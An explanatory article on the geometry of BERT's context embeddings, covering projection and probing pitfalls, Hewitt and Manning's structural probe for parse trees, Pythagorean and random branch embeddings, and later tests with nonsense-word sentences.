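# The geometry of BERT's internal representations, and how pictures and measurements of it can mislead

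## BERT's vectors and the tools used to see and measure them

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network for language that researchers at Google published in 2018. For each word or piece of a word in a sentence, it produces a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that can be treated as a point in space. BERT's training text has no labels for nouns, subjects or word meanings, yet programs built on its vectors do well at tasks that seem to require knowledge of all three. Researchers therefore study how the points lie relative to one another, hoping to learn what the network represents about grammar and meaning. They cannot draw the points directly, because the space has 768 or 1,024 dimensions rather than two or three.

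### From a sentence to context embeddings

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes how text becomes vectors. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words are single tokens and rarer ones are split into pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". The tokenizer also adds a special marker at the start of the input and a separator after each passage. For each token, BERT then looks up three learned vectors and adds them: one for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence (up to 512) and one for its segment (the first or second of two passages). The resulting vector has 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large.

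These sums enter a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large, and each layer turns the sequence of vectors into a new sequence of the same shape. Within a layer, several mechanisms called attention heads run in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every pair of tokens from dot products of their transformed vectors, and each token then receives a weighted mix of information from all the others, on its left and on its right. A small network then processes each token's vector separately.

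In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) use the term "context embedding" for the vector that BERT produces for one token in a particular sentence at a particular layer. Their accompanying notes, *Language, Context, and Geometry in Neural Networks*, use the word "hot" as an example. Before the first layer, the vector for "hot" is the same next to "dog", "sauce" or "day", apart from what the position and segment embeddings add. After some layers, each "hot" has a different vector.

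The choice of layer matters. Devlin and colleagues left BERT-base unchanged and fed its vectors to a separate network that finds names in news text. That network reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and completeness) of 91.0 with the input vectors, 94.9 with the last layer, and 95.6 with the second-to-last. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) cites several older studies in which BERT's middle layers captured linguistic features best. Early layers can be misleading. When Coenen and colleagues mapped 1,000 occurrences of a word such as "happy" at the first layer, the points formed a neat spiral ordered by the word's position in the sentence, not by its meaning.

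BERT learned its vectors through two training tasks. In the first, a program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and BERT has to predict the original token at each of those places from the final vector there. If the program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a mask symbol 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged 10% of the time. The input doesn't reliably show which tokens BERT will have to predict, so BERT has to keep a usable representation of every one. In the second task, BERT predicts whether one passage followed another in the source text or came from elsewhere. The training text, books and English Wikipedia, contained 3.3 billion words. Neither task directly trains BERT to represent distances, angles or parse trees, so any such structure in the vectors is a by-product.

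BERT-type encoders are still widely used for search and classification. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports 90 million downloads of BERT-base in March 2025 alone. The best-known modern redesign is ModernBERT, introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024). It keeps the masked-word task and the 768 and 1,024 dimensions, but it has 22 or 28 layers, handles position differently and accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. Successors include Weller's Ettin models, which range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, and the multilingual *mmBERT* (2025) and *MrBERT* (2026).

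### Why the arrangement should carry information

"Geometry" here means how context embeddings are arranged in space. Two embeddings can be near or far apart, and they can point in similar or different directions. A group of them can form a cluster. A property, such as whether a word is singular or plural, can correspond to a direction, so that moving along it changes the property. The information about a property can also lie in a subspace, which is a flat slice through the full space, like a plane through a room.

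There are decent reasons to expect something of this kind. A network can treat two words differently only if their vectors differ. Most of what BERT does with those vectors is multiply them by matrices and take dot products, and the results depend on the vectors' directions. There was also a precedent in Word2Vec, an earlier system with one fixed vector per word. Coenen and colleagues recall that its vectors for related words lay close together and that certain directions matched differences in meaning, number and tense.

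The training task seems to matter too. DeBERTaV3, a later encoder, was trained by replaced-token detection, in which it decides whether another program swapped each token. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Warner and colleagues in which DeBERTaV3-base beat BERT-base on a set of language-understanding tasks, 88.1 to 84.7, but scored only 20.2 against BERT's 38.9 on document search, where one vector has to represent a whole text. Shtopko and colleagues argue that guessing hidden words gives the last layer a reason to keep each token's identity and context, while giving a yes-or-no answer per token does not. Other researchers attribute the gap to DeBERTa's architecture. Shtopko and colleagues reply that DeBERTa models trained on masked words show no such gap, which is a good argument, though their own product is based on this explanation.

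BERT's attention heads multiply context embeddings by learned matrices before comparing them, and each head has its own matrices. BERT never computes the plain distance or the angle between the embeddings themselves. Researchers choose to measure plain distance, and a property that BERT uses heavily may barely affect it.

### Distance, angle and PCA

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ with $d$ coordinates,

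$$\|u-v\| = \sqrt{(u_1-v_1)^2 + \dots + (u_d-v_d)^2}.$$

Cosine similarity ignores length and compares directions only:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

where $u\cdot v$ is the dot product, $u_1v_1 + \dots + u_dv_d$. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and -1 for opposite ones.

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can rank a point's neighbours differently. Let $a=(1,0)$, $b=(10,0)$ and $c=(0,1)$. In Euclidean distance, $a$ is closer to $c$ (1.41) than to $b$ (9), but its cosine similarity is higher with $b$ (1, the maximum) than with $c$ (0). If all vectors are first scaled to length 1, the two rankings agree, because then $\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$.

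Principal component analysis, or PCA, makes a flat picture of a high-dimensional cloud. It first subtracts the average of all points, so that the cloud sits around the origin. Then it finds the direction along which the points spread most, measured by variance, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A two-dimensional PCA map plots each point by its coordinates along the first two directions. In matrix terms the directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along them. The share of the total spread that the map retains is its explained variance:

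$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_d}.$$

A PCA picture can hide the distance between points even when it keeps most of the variance. For example, the four points $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ have a variance of 2 along the horizontal axis and 0.5 along the vertical. A one-dimensional PCA picture keeps only the horizontal axis, which explains 80% of the variance, and puts the last two points on the same spot even though they are 2 apart.

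The first two principal components can also explain a sizable share of the variance in data that has no structure. Any ten points lie in a flat space of at most nine dimensions, no matter how many coordinates they have. The first two components therefore explain at least two ninths of their variance, or 22%, even if the points are pure noise. The same minimum applies to a PCA plot of a ten-word sentence. For a very large sample of noise spread evenly over 768 dimensions, the two components would explain about 0.3%.

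PCA is a linear projection, so it flattens the cloud of points without bending it. Many of the well-known pictures of BERT come instead from t-SNE and UMAP, which rearrange points to keep near neighbours together.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains on context embeddings, with BERT itself left unchanged, to test whether some property can be read from them. The simplest kind is linear. To test whether vectors distinguish nouns from other words, one learns a weight for each coordinate, $w$, and an offset $b$, and computes

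$$P(\text{noun}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

for each context embedding $h$. With $w=(2,-1)$, $b=0$ and $h=(1,0.5)$, the score $w\cdot h$ is 1.5 and the probability 0.82. If the probe does well on words that played no part in fitting it, there is some direction in the space along which nouns and other words separate.

Keeping BERT frozen is essential because fine-tuning it on the task would mix what its vectors already contain with what the extra training adds. *Lost in State Space* (2026) gives this reason when applying probes to a different type of language model.

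A probe can also be a matrix $B$ that reshapes the space, so that the distance between two words becomes $\|B(h_i-h_j)\|$. If $B$ keeps the first coordinate and drops the second, the points $(3,4)$ and $(3,-4)$, which were 8 apart, coincide. Training adjusts $B$ so that these distances match some linguistic quantity as closely as possible. A full square matrix for BERT-large has over a million adjustable entries, which gives the researcher a lot of freedom.

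According to Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a probe shows only whether a model encodes a property "in a manner extractable by my probe", not whether the model has learned it. A linear probe can fail even when the information is there. If one class of points sits at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and the other at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, no straight line separates them. A linear probe can also succeed on meaningless labels. In 768 dimensions, it can fit any assignment of two labels to 769 points, even a random one, unless the points happen to line up in some special way. Testing on fresh sentences removes much of that problem but not all of it, since the same words recur and a noun probe can score well by learning which words are usually nouns. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) traces a long dispute over BERT's layers to this worry that the probe itself may have learned the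 property it was supposed to detect.

### Two facts about high-dimensional space

Intuitions from two and three dimensions fail badly at 768, and two departures matter especially for BERT.

In high-dimensional space, two random directions are usually nearly at right angles. If two vectors of length 1 have independent random directions in $d$ dimensions, we can rotate the space so that one lies along the first axis. Their cosine similarity is then the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages $1/d$. The cosine has mean 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$. In two dimensions the standard deviation is 0.71, and all angles are common. In 768 dimensions it is 0.036, so about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between -0.07 and 0.07, which puts them within about four degrees of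 a right angle.

So a cosine of 0.3, which sounds weak, would be more than eight standard deviations from chance if BERT's vectors pointed evenly in all directions. But they are anisotropic, meaning they favor some directions over others, so the baseline for a cosine in BERT has to come from measuring random pairs of its own vectors. Near-orthogonality also affects distances. After several steps of length 1 in random directions, the squared distance from the start is close to the number of steps, by the Pythagorean theorem, because the steps are almost perpendicular to one another. An orderly relation between distance and step count can therefore arise without design.

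The other fact is that multiplying a set of points by a suitably scaled random matrix can reduce them to $k$ dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss result, a number of dimensions proportional to $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to keep every pairwise distance among $n$ points within a relative error $\varepsilon$, regardless of the original number of dimensions. If the matrix entries are normally distributed, the typical relative error in one squared distance is $\sqrt{2/k}$. This is 12.5% for 128 dimensions but 100% for two, so the result does not ensure that a two-dimensional map preserves distances.

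Coenen and colleagues show the effect in BERT. They used distances between context embeddings to choose the right dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. This method scored 71.1 with the full 768 dimensions and 69.6 after a random projection to 128. At 16 dimensions the score dropped to 61.0, below the 64.8 from always choosing the most common meaning. A property that remains readable after a projection to a hundred or so dimensions therefore need not lie in a special subspace, since almost any projection of that size might have preserved it.

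### No direct view

People cannot see 768 dimensions, so every claim about BERT's geometry relies on a projection to a few dimensions, a summary number or a trained probe. Each of these can hide real structure or show structure that does not exist. In the four-point example, a projection merges separate points, and in the example with 769 random labels, a probe finds a rule where there is none. A summary number can be nearly the same for very different arrangements of vectors. For example, the average cosine similarity between pairs in a large set is close to 0 both when the vectors spread evenly in all directions and when half point one way and half point exactly the opposite way. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) notes that some published conclusions about how evenly transformer language models use their space depend on brittle metrics of this sort.

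The usual safeguard is to run the same analysis on random, shuffled or untrained material as a control, which shows what would appear without the claimed structure. For a PCA plot of a ten-word sentence, the control is a plot of ten random vectors, and its two axes will explain at least 22% of the variance.

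## Parse trees found in the distances between word vectors

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) reported that one matrix can reshape BERT's space so that distances between words match distances in the sentence's parse tree, even though BERT's training included no parse trees. The finding led to many more papers, including a mathematical explanation and a set of pictures by Coenen, Reif and colleagues, but the measurements hold up better than the pictures.

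### Dependency trees

A dependency tree describes the grammar of a sentence as links between pairs of words. Every word except the root, usually the main verb, depends on one other word, called its head, so a sentence of $n$ words has $n-1$ links. In "The small dog barked", the root is "barked". "Dog" depends on "barked" as its subject, and "the" and "small" depend on "dog". Exactly one path connects any two words, and the number of links on it is their parse tree distance. "Dog" is one link from "barked", and "small" is two links from it.

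Tree distance can differ sharply from distance in the text. Stanford NLP gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" and "was" are adjacent, and "the store was out of food" would be a grammatical sentence, but the chef is the one out of food. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, through "to", "ran" and "chef". Knowing who is out of food would help a model guess missing words, because a chef without food is likely to buy ingredients in the next sentence.

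Joining every pair of words at tree distance 1 rebuilds the parse tree, except for the direction of its links. If the distances between a sentence's word vectors matched its tree distances, the vectors would therefore contain the whole tree apart from those directions.

### The matrix and its training

Hewitt and Manning did not expect to find such a match in the raw embeddings, which hold many other kinds of information about each word. They therefore used a matrix probe $B$ with $k$ rows, which turns each embedding $h$ into a vector $Bh$ with $k$ coordinates. The predicted tree distance between words $i$ and $j$ is the squared Euclidean distance after this step:

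$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2 = (h_i-h_j)^\top B^\top B\,(h_i-h_j).$$

The same $B$ has to work for every sentence. Fitting a separate matrix to each sentence would not show that the vectors encode parse trees, because a matrix can map any linearly independent vectors to any arrangement of points, including a perfect tree.

The correct trees came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text in which annotators marked the grammar by hand and a program converted their markings into dependency links. Hewitt and Manning ran the sentences through BERT and averaged the vectors of any word that the tokenizer had split. They then adjusted $B$ step by step to reduce

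$$\sum_{\text{sentences}}\left(\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl|\,\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2-T_{ij}\Bigr|\right),$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the tree distance between words $i$ and $j$, and $n$ is the number of words in the sentence. If two words are three links apart and the predicted value is 2.4, the pair contributes 0.6 to the inner sum. A sentence of $n$ words has $n^2$ ordered pairs, so the division keeps long sentences from dominating. The absolute value is essential, although Stanford NLP's online explanation leaves it out. Without it, training could lower the sum forever by pushing all words farther apart.

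For a new sentence, $B$ gives a predicted distance between each pair of words. The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ words with the smallest total distance. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) compute it with Kruskal's algorithm in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*. The algorithm goes through the pairs from nearest to farthest and links each pair unless earlier links already connect the two words. It stops when all the words are connected.

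This procedure uses only the order of the distances, so the tree can be entirely right even when the distances themselves are inaccurate. It also returns a tree for any input, including random points, so getting a tree is not evidence that the vectors encode a parse tree. The test is how many of the tree's links match the annotators'.

Distance is the same in both directions, so this tree doesn't show which word of a linked pair is the head. For that, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe with its own matrix. Limisiewicz and Mareček, in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020), write out its loss for a sentence of $s$ words as

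$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_i\left|\,\|w_i\|_T-\|Bh_i\|^2\,\right|,$$

where $\|w_i\|_T$ is the word's depth, meaning the number of links between it and the root. In "The small dog barked", the depths are 0 for "barked", 1 for "dog" and 2 for the other two words. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root, and the deeper word of any linked pair is the dependent.

Neither matrix gives the type of a link, such as subject or object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) therefore extends the method so that the direction of the difference between two words' vectors represents the type.

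### How well the probe recovers trees

The main score is UUAS, the percentage of true links that appear in the predicted tree, excluding punctuation. It can hide errors at longer range, so Hewitt and Manning also computed the Spearman correlation between true and predicted distances, which compares their rankings. They averaged this correlation across sentences of the same length, then across lengths from 5 to 50 words. For the depth probe, they counted how often it picked the right root and computed a similar correlation for depth.

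They compared BERT with ELMo, an earlier language model made of recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. Four baselines show how far one can get without learned syntax:

- The linear baseline joins each word to the next in a chain and uses no vectors.
- ELMo layer 0 provides word vectors that ELMo computes from spelling alone, with no information about context or position.
- The decay baseline gives each word a weighted average of all the layer 0 vectors in its sentence. The weight halves with each word of distance.
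- The random projection baseline passes the layer 0 vectors through a recurrent layer of ELMo's size with random, untrained weights.

| Vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation | Correct root (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Decay | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random projection | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
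| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The probe on BERT-large scores 82.5%, which means it gets three or four of the 19 links in a 20-word sentence wrong. That would be poor for a parser, and Hewitt and Manning grant that a deep network trained on the same vectors would almost certainly parse better. They wanted a strict test, so they allowed $B$ only to rotate, stretch, shrink or discard directions, and required it to get the distance between every pair of words right, not just the links.

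The baselines are evidence that $B$ did not simply learn to parse. On ELMo's context-free vectors, the probe recovers fewer links than the chain does. The random projection scores higher, at 59.8%, but Hewitt and Manning describe its trees as mostly simple variations on the chain. ELMo layer 1 has the same capacity and scores 77.0%, so training on text accounts for about 17 points. The comparison is less direct for BERT because the table has no BERT with random weights.

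The root scores need more caution than the UUAS. ELMo's context-free vectors already pick the right root in 54.3% of sentences, presumably because roots are mostly verbs and verbs can often be recognized by their spelling. BERT-large's 90.1% is still far better, but it should be compared with that 54.3% rather than the chain's 2.9%.

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning tried both plain and squared distance during training. Squared distance consistently worked better, though they left the reason open. The choice affects how closely the predicted values can fit the true ones, but not how they read off the tree, because taking square roots leaves the order of the distances unchanged.

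Coenen and colleagues supplied an explanation. An arrangement of a tree's nodes is isometric if the Euclidean distance between any two nodes equals their tree distance. Almost no tree can be arranged isometrically, in any number of dimensions. Take a root $R$ with three children $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$, and suppose a function $f$ places them isometrically. $C_1$ and $C_2$ must each be 1 away from $R$ and 2 away from each other. This is possible only if $R$ lies halfway between them, since any bend at $R$ would bring them closer than 2. Hence $f(C_2)=2f(R)-f(C_1)$. The same argument for $C_1$ and $C_3$ gives $f(C_3)=2f(R)-f(C_1)$. So $C_2$ and $C_3$ land on the same point, although they should be 2 apart.

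The same problem arises at any word with three links, whichever of its neighbours is the head, so only parse trees that are chains have an isometric arrangement. Even the four-word sentence "The small dog barked" has none, because "dog" is linked to all three of the other words.

If squared distance has to equal tree distance, the difficulty disappears. Coenen and colleagues call such a placement a Pythagorean embedding, and they prove that every tree with $n$ nodes has one in $n-1$ dimensions. Put the root at the origin. Give each of the other $n-1$ nodes an axis of its own, and let $e_i$ be the vector of length 1 along the axis of node $t_i$. Then place each node one step away from its parent:

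$$f(t_i)=f(\text{parent}(t_i))+e_i.$$

A node's position then has a 1 on its own axis and on the axis of each ancestor below the root, and 0 on every other axis. When we subtract the positions of two nodes $x$ and $y$, the entries for their shared ancestors cancel, leaving one entry of $1$ or $-1$ for each link on the path between them. If the path has $m$ links, then $\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2=m$, as required.

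For "The small dog barked", let "dog" have the first axis, "the" the second and "small" the third. The positions are

- barked: $(0,0,0)$
- dog: $(1,0,0)$
- the: $(1,1,0)$
- small: $(1,0,1)$

The four points sit on corners of a cube. The words in each linked pair (barked–dog, dog–the and dog–small) differ in one coordinate, so the squared distance between them is 1. The words in each of the other three pairs (barked–the, barked–small and the–small) differ in two coordinates, so the squared distance is 2. All six squared distances equal the corresponding distances in the tree.

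If we drop the third coordinate to draw the sentence on paper, the drawing distorts the tree, which is intact in three dimensions. "Small" moves to $(1,0)$, the same point as "dog". Its squared distance from "the" shrinks from 2 to 1, so two unlinked words appear as close as linked ones.

All Pythagorean embeddings of a given tree are the same up to rotation, reflection and shifting, because their distances agree. The exponent 2 is also the smallest that works for every tree. Suppose the distance raised to some power $p$ below 2 has to equal tree distance, and a tree has its root at the origin with $k$ children. The children are vectors of length 1, and each pair must satisfy $\|v_i-v_j\|^p=2$. The squared length of the vectors' sum can't be negative, so the average dot product between two different children is at least $-1/(k-1)$. At least one pair is therefore no farther apart than $\sqrt{2+2/(k-1)}$.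 As $k$ grows, this bound approaches $\sqrt2$, and $(\sqrt2)^p$ is less than 2, so with enough children some pair is too close together. For $p=1.5$, this happens with five children.

The theorem shows that squared distance can fit a tree exactly, but not that BERT should contain one. A reviewer of Coenen and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, objected that the proof covers one tree at a time, while Hewitt and Manning's probe works approximately for all sentences. The objection is fair, because only the experiment supports the claim that a single matrix works for thousands of sentences in BERT.

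The theorem may also explain a result that puzzled Hewitt and Manning. When they varied the number of rows in $B$, accuracy stopped improving at about 64 or 128 for ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large. An exact Pythagorean embedding of $n$ words needs $n-1$ dimensions, so 64 dimensions are enough for sentences of up to 65 words, which covers nearly all newspaper text. The similar rank in the three models could simply reflect the lengths of the sentences in the treebank. Chi, Hewitt and Manning, in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020), call the part of the space that $B$ keeps the "syntactic subspace". A rank of 128 doesn't suggest an especially compact code, since even a random projection to 128 dimensions would roughly preserve the distances that a full-size $B$ produces.

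### Trees from random branches

The proof gives each word its own exact axis, which nothing in BERT's training would produce. Coenen and colleagues show that random directions work nearly as well. In their random branch embedding, the root is again at the origin, and every other node's position is its parent's position plus a random vector. The $d$ coordinates of each random vector are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so the vector's squared length averages 1.

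Consider two nodes $x$ and $y$ at tree distance $m$. The difference of their positions is a sum of $m$ independent random vectors, some with a minus sign, which makes no difference to a normal distribution centred on 0. Each coordinate of the sum has variance $m/d$. The squared distance is therefore $m/d$ times a sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables, which has a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom:

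$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2=\frac{m}{d}\,\chi^2_d.$$

The chi-squared variable has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. The squared distance thus has mean $m$ and variance $(m/d)^2\cdot 2d=2m^2/d$, and its standard deviation is

$$m\sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}.$$

The appendix to Coenen and colleagues' paper gives a different expression, $\sqrt{m/2k}$, where $k$ is apparently the number of dimensions. This is wrong because it doesn't follow from the distribution they derive in their proof. For five links in 1,024 dimensions, the correct value is 0.22, but their expression gives 0.05. Their main conclusion still holds, because the correct value also shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows.

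The random version suggests a simple explanation of Hewitt and Manning's result. Tree geometry appears whenever each word's vector, after multiplication by $B$, is its head's vector plus a part that is independent of the other words' parts. BERT wouldn't need to compute the distance between "small" and "barked" or store a tree anywhere. If the vector for "small" is built this way from the vector for "dog", and the vector for "dog" from the vector for "barked", the squared distance between "small" and "barked" will be about 2. PAIR, the Google research group that published a companion note to the paper, describes a similar process that starts from random positions and repeatedly moves each child closer to its parent's position plus the child's own fixed vector. Each move uses only local information, yet the result approximates a Pythagorean embedding of the whole tree.

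This makes the result less mysterious and somewhat weaker. Hewitt and Manning stress that the probe captures distances between all pairs of words, which they regard as a global property of the space. On the random branch account, the global distances follow from the local links. But BERT still has to identify each word's head, which requires a good deal of grammatical information in a sentence like "The chef who ran to the store was out of food".

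Attention is the obvious way for a word to take information from its head, the word it depends on. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) point to an earlier study of the attention mechanisms in BERT that track grammar. In most of these mechanisms, the dependent word attends mainly to its head, which is the direction the random branch account requires.

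Coenen and colleagues tested directly whether attention weights contain dependency links. For each ordered pair of words, they collected the weight from every attention head in every layer of BERT-base, 144 numbers in all, and trained linear classifiers on these lists. One classifier decided whether the two words were linked and was right in 85.8% of cases. The other, given that a link existed, chose among 30 types and was right in 71.9%. Always guessing the most common type, the link from a word to its preposition, would have been right for only 12% of the test examples. The second classifier found 97% of the links between prepositions and their objects, but only 8% of those between a main clause and an adverbial clause.

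The 85.8% is harder to judge because a simple rule based on word distance would already beat the 50% expected from guessing on a test where half of the pairs had a link. The linear chain's UUAS of 48.9% means that nearly half of all links join neighbouring words. In a 20-word sentence, a rule that calls neighbours linked and all other pairs unlinked would score about 72% on such a balanced test, if the unlinked pairs are a random selection. After a reviewer asked for a comparison, Coenen and colleagues promised to add baselines in the reply that NeurIPS published, but their revised paper still reports the two accuracies without any. Attention weights do seem to carry information about grammar, but it remains unclear how much of the 85.8% comes from grammar and how much from word distance.

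### What the tree pictures contain

Coenen and colleagues also drew BERT's parse trees. For each picture, they took a sentence from the Penn Treebank, extracted its context embeddings at layer 16 of BERT-large, multiplied them by Hewitt and Manning's trained matrix, and used PCA to reduce the result from 1,024 dimensions to two. They then drew a line between each pair of words with a dependency link. A line's colour shows how much the pair's distance before PCA differs from the true tree distance, and dotted lines join words that have no dependency link but are much closer than they should be.

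The pictures look like trees, with branches that spread out from the main verb, but two steps in making them would produce some of that appearance anyway. Hewitt and Manning trained the matrix on human parses to arrange words this way. The solid lines also come from the human parse of the sentence, not from the vectors, so a line would connect a word to its correct head even if BERT had placed the word on the wrong side of the picture.

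As a control, Coenen and colleagues show BERT's picture of the sentence "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels" next to an exact Pythagorean embedding of the same tree, several random branch embeddings, and several versions in which each word has an independent random position. All of them have the same lines. BERT's picture resembles the exact and random branch versions more than the fully random ones. This rules out the lines alone as the source of the resemblance, but the comparison is made by eye and covers only one sentence. It also does not control for the effect of training the matrix. A fairer control would apply the same procedure to the random projection baseline, where a trained matrix already recovers 59.8% of the links.

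PCA adds a distortion that depends on the shape of the tree. If the Pythagorean embedding is exact, a flat picture of "The small dog barked" keeps 89% of the variance and puts "dog" in the middle of a triangle formed by the other three words. A chain of ten words keeps 78%. But if nine words all depend on one head, the points spread equally in eight directions, and the picture keeps only 25%, barely above the minimum for ten random points. One sentence's picture can therefore look more muddled than another's even when BERT represents both equally well.

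The reviewer who questioned the 85.8% also complained that the paper pictured only one or two trees. Coenen and colleagues added more examples and replied that this part of their work took Hewitt and Manning's result for granted and aimed to explore how BERT's trees differ from ideal ones. The pictures are adequate for that purpose, since they show prepositions unusually close to the words they relate to, as in "part of" and "sale of", and pairs of nouns farther apart than expected. But they add little to the UUAS as evidence that BERT contains parse trees at all.

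### Some links are longer than others

In an exact Pythagorean embedding, every link has a squared length of 1. Coenen and colleagues measured the average squared length of each type of link in BERT over a large set of Penn Treebank sentences and found averages from around 1.2 to 2.5. The shortest included links between a verb and its particle ("shut down") and between a main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause ("burned because I forgot them"). The longest included links inside fixed expressions ("as well as"), between loosely joined clauses, and between a passive verb and its auxiliary ("was sold").

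Averages that differ this much suggest more than random error. Coenen and colleagues took them as a sign that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative side that ordinary dependency grammar lacks. In one version of this idea, described in PAIR's note, BERT assigns each link a weight. Trees with weighted links also have Pythagorean embeddings, in which a link of weight $w$ becomes a branch of length $\sqrt w$ and the squared distance between two words is the sum of the weights along the path between them. The note also mentions that the lengths may instead reflect something non-syntactic, such as the number of words between the two linked words.

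How far apart two words are in the sentence doesn't fully explain the longest and shortest links between vectors. A passive verb and its auxiliary are usually adjacent or nearly so, yet their link is among the longest. The link between the verbs of a main clause and an adverbial clause is among the shortest, though the verbs are often many words apart. Some other property of the words could be responsible, and the averages alone can't distinguish its effect from that of a grammatical weight.

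Results from Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that the probe finds long links more easily than short ones. They trained structural probes with 64 rows on BERT-base, using the same treebank, and split UUAS by the type of link. Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries were among the types the probe recovered best, and adverbial clauses came last. The comparison is rough because the measurements come from different sizes of BERT, but the pattern is possible because a link enters the spanning tree when no chain of shorter links connects its two words. An auxiliary far from its verb can therefore still be attached correctly if it is even farther from every other word, while a short link between two clauses can be left out if other pairs of words from those clauses are closer.

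Word distance helps predict which links the probe recovers. In a regression over 42 types of link, Vigneaux and colleagues explained 74% of the variation in recovery with three quantities. Recovery was worse for link types whose words were farther apart on average, and for those whose heads varied more in meaning. For a given average distance, recovery was better when the distances were more spread out. The results were similar for DeBERTaV3, ModernBERT and two GPT models, but not for a relative of BERT trained on sentences with their words shuffled.

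Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that these models' knowledge of a grammatical relation depends partly on the particular words involved, so it isn't fully abstract. A correlation over 42 link types, with one trained probe for each stage of each model, is not enough to establish this. The evidence that word distance matters is stronger. Using controlled sentences, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probe is biased towards links between nearby words, though it still recovers far more true links than word distance or the untransformed embeddings do.

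## Testing the parse-tree probe with nonsense words and controlled sentences

A structural probe can recover more than four fifths of the links in newspaper sentences, but part of that score could come from cues other than grammar. In "The hungry dog ate the bone", anyone who knows the words can guess that "hungry" goes with "dog" and "ate" with "bone", without parsing the sentence. Word order also helps, because many links join neighbouring words. Researchers have since tested the probe on sentences that lack these cues and compared it with other probes. They have also altered BERT's vectors to find out whether BERT uses parse trees.

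### Nonsense words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested probes on sentences with ordinary grammar but hardly any meaning, which they call Jabberwocky sentences after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They took sentences from the test portion of the English Web Treebank, a collection of web text with hand-annotated dependency trees, and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords, which look like English but mean nothing. They had 1,361 pseudowords and added regular endings such as "-s" and "-ed" by rule. They matched each pseudoword to the original word's detailed part of speech, including number or tense. "The small dog barked" could become "The sloob dask florbed". They kept words such as "the" and "of", so the original parse tree still applied.

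They trained the probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences and tested them on 1,398 others, each in its original form and in a nonsense form. A probe that relied on grammar alone should score the same on both. The vectors came from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a BERT variant with a revised training procedure) and GPT-2, which reads only from left to right.

One of the two probes was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which they scored by the correlation between predicted and true tree distances. The other, the perceptron probe, also learns a single matrix $B$, but its training loss compares two trees:

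$$\sum_{(i,j)\in T} d_B(i,j)\;-\;\min_{T'}\sum_{(i,j)\in T'} d_B(i,j).$$

The first sum is the total predicted length of the links in the correct tree $T$, and the second is the total length of the shortest tree that connects all the words. Suppose the probe gives the three correct links in "The small dog barked" a total length of 3.7, including 1.5 for the link between "small" and "dog", but puts "the" and "small" only 0.9 apart. The shortest tree replaces the 1.5 link with the incorrect 0.9 link, so its total is 3.1 and the loss is 0.6. Training pulls "small" towards "dog" and away from "the". Once the correct tree is the shortest, the loss is zero, even if the predicted distances are still inaccurate. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored this probe by UUAS.

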